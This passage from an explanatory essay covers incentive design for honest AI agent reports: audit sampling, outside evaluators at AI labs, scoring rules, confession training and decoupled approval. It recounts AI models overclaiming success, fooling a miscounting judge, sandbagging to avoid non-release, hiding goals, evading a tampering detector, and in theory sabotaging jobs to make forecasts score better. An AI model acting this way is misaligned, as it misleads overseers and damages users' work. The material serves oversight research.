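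Some models score their own work more harshly than they score other models' work. Of 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own work, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. So an operator can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

Why a checker missed an error matters less to an operator who only wants to catch errors. If a checker approves a faulty migration because it misunderstands the same database command as the agent, the records are just as damaged as if the checker had favored the agent. But the cause affects the remedy, because hiding the agent's name from the checker might reduce favoritism but can't correct a misunderstanding.

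### Is a second copy like an in-house actuary?

A second copy of the agent is more like an outside actuary than an in-house one. At weak unlisted insurers, reserves were lower when an employee certified them, possibly because employees depend on management for pay and promotion. A second copy has no job to lose, and in a new conversation it isn't continuing its own earlier work. The main problem is that it had the same training as the agent it is checking. If that training rewarded unjustified claims of success, the copy may accept such claims too easily, and it probably won't notice errors that come from gaps in its knowledge.

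A checker supplied by the agent's developer is a closer parallel to an in-house actuary, because the developer gains when customers see favorable reports. Using a different model as the checker would not remove that conflict of interest if the developer chose and trained it.

For important work, an operator can use a checker from another model family and give it the transcript instead of the agent's summary. This won't remove every shared error, since models from different companies often agree on wrong predictions. Where possible, it is better to add a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as counting the records in both databases.

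### How many reports to check

An operator with thousands of reports doesn't have to check them all to discover a common problem. If a share q of the reports is false and the operator checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% are false, the chance that 60 random reports are all true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The operator therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. Rarer problems require much larger samples:

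| Share of reports with the problem | Reports to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In everyday coding, 37% of reports contained some kind of unfaithful claim, and 2% contained severe overselling. At those rates, checking seven reports would usually be enough to find an unfaithful claim, but finding a case of severe overselling would take about 150.

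If the operator checks 60 reports and finds none false, the true rate of false reports is probably below 5%, but not necessarily zero. If three are false, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. A sample of 60 is therefore useful for detecting a problem, but too small to measure it well or to tell whether one agent is better than another.

The table assumes that the check catches every false report. If it catches only 87% of them, which was FaithDetector's recall for individual claims, the operator needs 68 reports instead of 59 at a false-report rate of 5%. If it catches only 60%, which was the recall of the simple request, the operator needs 99.

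The reports also have to come from the whole range of the agent's work. Sixty reports on the same project may all be accurate because the project was easy, or all contain the same error. The operator should choose the reports after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't predict which ones somebody will check. Lijo's experiment suggests that the agent's stated error rate is a poor guide to how many to check.

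Random sampling is as likely to select a report that miscounts to-do files as one that falsely claims a backup exists. Before any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting the old customer database, the operator should check the report that the step relies on. Sampling is better suited to routine reports.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also report on themselves, and outsiders rarely see the records behind their claims. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which publishes its own results. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

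OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access is limited, but they may explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception.

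Giving evaluators access to evidence doesn't guarantee that others can check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose those removals. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

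An insurer's Actuarial Report is also confidential, but the insurer's regulator can read it. A UK parliamentary committee asked about the removed evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

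## Can an agent be rewarded for honest estimates?

A principal can reward an agent for honest estimates if somebody eventually learns the true value and the agent gains nothing by changing that value. An agent that does the work it forecasts can change the true value, so the reward has to cover the work as well as the forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Wu (2025), a thesis on the trustworthiness of AI systems, traces the idea to work by McCarthy in 1956. A common example is the squared-error score. The agent reports a probability r that the job will succeed, and its loss is

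(r − y)²

where y is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the agent believes that its database migration has a 0.6 chance of success.

| Report | Loss if it succeeds (chance 0.6) | Loss if it fails (chance 0.4) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If the true chance is p and the agent reports r, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only (r − p)², which is zero when r = p.

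Exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore lowers the agent's expected score by 0.09, but the agent may gain more than that outside the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that experts often care which decision the principal makes. If the agent's honest estimate is p, it gains w for each unit it adds to its report, and the score has weight k, then its best report is p + w/(2k). With w = 0.2 and k = 1, an agent that believes 0.6 reports 0.7.

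In training, such a score would also penalize sincere overconfidence, like that of the models in OWE-Bench.

### When the forecaster also does the work

Even an honest forecaster has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is largest when the outcome is hardest to predict. An agent can reduce this loss by making the outcome more predictable. If it damages the migration so that the chance of success falls to 0.05, and truthfully reports 0.05, its expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.0475. Raising the chance to 0.95 would reduce the loss by the same amount, but that is harder than breaking the database.

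*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that may encourage sabotage by letting people bet on whether its new product will be released successfully. The paper studies scoring rules that do not create such an incentive.

With the squared-error score, the operator can add a reward V for success. An honest forecaster then expects

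pV − p(1 − p) = p² − (1 − V)p

An agent that makes the job certain to fail gets 0, so it gains from sabotage when p is below 1 − V. With a reward V of 0.5, it would gain from sabotaging a job with a 0.3 chance of success but not one with a 0.6 chance. If V is at least 1, the slope of the expression, 2p − (1 − V), is never negative for p between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains by lowering the chance of success.

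If the score has weight k, V must be at least k, so the operator can also make sabotage unprofitable by giving accuracy less weight. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies similar reasoning to experts who influence which action a principal takes. The principal rewards the expert for a good result, then adds an accuracy score too small to make the expert prefer a worse action. But a small accuracy score also does less to discourage exaggeration. With w = 0.2 and k = 0.25, the agent that believes 0.6 does best by reporting 1.

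Shi and colleagues found that when n agents make forecasts, preventing harmful incentives can cost the principal on the order of n times as much in the worst case. Intuitively, every agent that could spoil the job needs its own stake in the job's success.

An agent can also make outcomes more predictable through its advice. Suppose one migration method has a 0.6 chance of success and another has 0.05. If the agent reports 0.04 for the better method and 0.05 for the worse one, the operator picks the worse one and the agent's expected loss is 0.0475. Nobody tries the better method, so nobody discovers the false forecast. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how to reward one expert for being honest about both the best action and its likely result. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Hudson, instead has several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Steering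 the operator toward an easy forecast gives none of them an advantage. If the forecasters are copies of one model, they might still misjudge the better method in the same way.

### Forecasting how long the work will take

An agent that forecasts how long its work will take has another way to game its score: it can slow down to match its forecast. Suppose a job will take 8 or 12 hours with equal probability. An honest forecast is 10 hours, which misses by two hours either way, but an agent that forecasts 12 and idles when it finishes early is always exactly right.

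Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, describe a family of scores that prevent this by also rewarding speed. For jobs that take less than 20 hours, one such score is

−(forecast − actual)² − actual × (40 − actual)

| Strategy | Average squared error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 10, finish as soon as possible | 4 | −300 |
| Forecast 12, always take 12 | 0 | −336 |

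The honest agent now does better despite its less accurate forecast. In the paper, a manager forecasts a worker's completion time using information from the worker. If both are scored suitably, they can't gain by agreeing to pad the forecast.

Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can pretend not to have finished a task but can't falsely claim to have finished it. AI agents often make that false claim, so an operator would need to check the outcome before using such a score.

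### When the estimate sets the target

A forecast often becomes the target for the job. If an agent expects to convert 120 scripts but will be judged against its own forecast, it has a reason to forecast 80. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman analyzed a scheme that the Soviet Union introduced in 1971 to stop its enterprises from understating what they could produce.

Planners gave an enterprise a tentative target T₀ and a bonus B for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose its own target T, which changed the bonus. After it had produced Y, it received

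- B + β(T − T₀) + α(Y − T) if it met or exceeded its target
- B + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − Y) if it fell short

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The enterprise earns more for an extra unit if it promised that unit (β) than if it didn't (α). If it promises a unit and doesn't produce it, the penalty (γ) is larger than what the promise earned (β).

Suppose an agent knows it can convert 120 scripts. The tentative target is 100, the bonus is 50, and the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3.

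| Target it chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment for 120 scripts | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +20 | 70 |
| 120 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 140 | 130 | −60 | 70 |

If the agent is unsure how many scripts it can convert, its best target is the one it expects to meet with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α)

With coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, the probability of meeting the target is one half. If every number from 100 to 140 is equally likely, the agent chooses a target of 120. Raising γ to 5 increases the probability to three quarters and lowers the target to 110. The agent is still revealing what it believes, but the operator has to read the figure as a cautious estimate.

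This result assumes that the agent maximizes its average bonus, that somebody measures the output reliably, and that current output doesn't affect future terms. A risk-averse agent chooses a lower target. An agent that can work harder may do so to avoid missing its target, which makes the output more predictable.

The assumption about future terms is the hardest to satisfy. In the example, the agent earns 40 more by being honest than by choosing a target of 100 and stopping there. But if the operator responds by permanently raising the tentative target to 120, the agent earns 40 less in every later period for the same work. After two such periods, it would have earned more by holding back. Weitzman expected that fixing the scheme's terms for years in advance would reduce this "ratchet" problem but not remove it. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because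 planners raised later targets.

An AI agent that runs for only one job may have nothing to gain from an easier target on the next one, unless its training rewarded results over several jobs. The scheme could work for forecasts of a job's computing cost, which the operator can compare with the bill. Weitzman suggested a similar use for contractors' cost estimates.

### Paying for an admission of failure

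During training, a developer can encourage honesty by rewarding a model for admitting failure. In the earlier example, where 20% of reports were checked, the penalty for a detected false report had to be 4 if an admission earned nothing. The table shows how rewarding admissions changes the required penalty. It also shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, if attempting the task reduces the reward by 0.2 and the model can still admit failure afterwards.

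| Reward for admitting failure | Penalty needed for a detected false report | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0 | Never pays |

A generous reward for admitting that a task can't be solved therefore makes giving up more attractive. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, penalties alone can encourage agents to hide their cheating, but rewarding these admissions and checking some of them can make honesty the better strategy.

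*Honesty Is a Race* shows that the size of the reward matters. Two small models were trained to judge whether programs were correct. They earned a fixed reward b for answering "correct", an answer that nobody checked, and a reward r for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail. Before training, about 70% of the inputs they offered for buggy programs worked. If p is that success rate, calling a buggy program buggy should earn more on average than calling it correct when pr is greater than b. None of the runs above that threshold ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct. But when pr was three times b, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

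Asking for honesty is easier, but it doesn't always work. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents could not pursue a user's goal without misleading someone, revealing a confidential reason or refusing to explain. False claims came from 28 of 100 agents when they were also told to be honest, compared with 30 when they weren't. Guo and colleagues' instruction to report problems worked much better, perhaps because their agents had no secret to protect.

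### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025), from OpenAI, describes a way to reward honesty separately from the task. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

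OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all cases, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the model failed to confess a larger share of its misbehavior. For example, if it misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess in 8.8% of those.

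In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. The AI judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a judge that the model can fool may still be good enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. In its confession, the model may also fool the judge half the time by denying that it cheated, but it can easily prove that it cheated by showing how. If the judge accepts that proof more than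 half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

The argument is weaker when the judge cannot find the fault. If a denial would succeed 95% of the time, an honest confession has to succeed even more often to be the better choice. Verifying "I found no problems" may also be as hard for the judge as checking the work itself.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that sincerely overestimates the hours it saved would have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. The trained model more often admitted that its misbehavior had broken an instruction, where it had previously said it was unsure. This may reflect greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty.

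Results also got worse on one test, in which a model was warned that a high score would prevent its release and could answer badly on purpose to avoid this. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues warn that even a model that answers their questions honestly may not reveal problems they didn't think to ask about.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) tested a related method shortly before OpenAI published its work. Li trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. This also made the models more likely to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them. Questioning the trained models detected these goals almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98), while the original model lied under the same conditions.

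Confession training changes the model that does the work, so it could affect the work too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by confining honest reporting to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had earlier proposed another way to stop an agent from gaining by corrupting its own score. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

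Suppose a supervisor would rate honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating the system records. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and work earns 1. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training still favors work.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The system stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents could move.

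| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector recognized tampering by agents trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time. An agent rewarded for honesty by a detector of false reports could also learn to evade that detector. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which rates each action on its own. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% in a second pair of agents that used a different learning method.

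Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences and that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. In the experiment, a trained network acted as the supervisor. A false report that all tests passed violates the equal-effect assumption because it makes one piece of work look better without raising the ratings of the alternatives, so decoupled approval would not prevent ordinary overclaiming. Confession training later used a different kind of separation, between the reward for the task and the reward for the report.

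### Holding back the reward until settlement

An operator can hold back part of the reward until the true outcome is known. For example, it might pay a developer 70 when an agent finishes a migration and another 30 after six months, if the accounts still balance. This works only if the delayed payment is large enough. If a false success report helps the developer win another contract worth 40, losing 30 won't deter the developer.

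Long delays also weaken the incentive to be honest. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a leading forecaster discussing a question on the forecasting platform Foretell about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies. A "yes" could earn points quickly, but a "no" would probably take five years to settle. By then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". This gave the forecaster a reason to overstate the chance of a lawsuit.

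A developer can store a model's forecast, score it when the outcome is known, and use the score in later training. This doesn't require offering the model a distant reward. But if the outcome takes five years, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then, and the lesson may not apply to its successor.

Basing a reward on an early estimate of the outcome shortens the wait but can reward an estimate that later proves inaccurate. For example, a bonus for the accuracy of Nationwide's 2006 reserve would have seemed deserved after two years but not after five.

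Waiting doesn't help with estimates of hours saved, because no one observes how long the work would have taken without AI. For small jobs, an operator could find out by choosing 5% of them at random, after the agent has made its estimates, and having people repeat them without AI. Scoring only those jobs and multiplying the scores by 20 gives the agent the same average incentive as scoring every job. The people must not have seen the agent's solutions. Their speed will also vary, so the operator would need many repeated jobs to measure bias well.

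Few operators would pay a team to repeat a six-month migration just to check an agent's estimate. They could instead reward the agent when its estimate agrees with those of other agents, but agents can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they are copies of one model.
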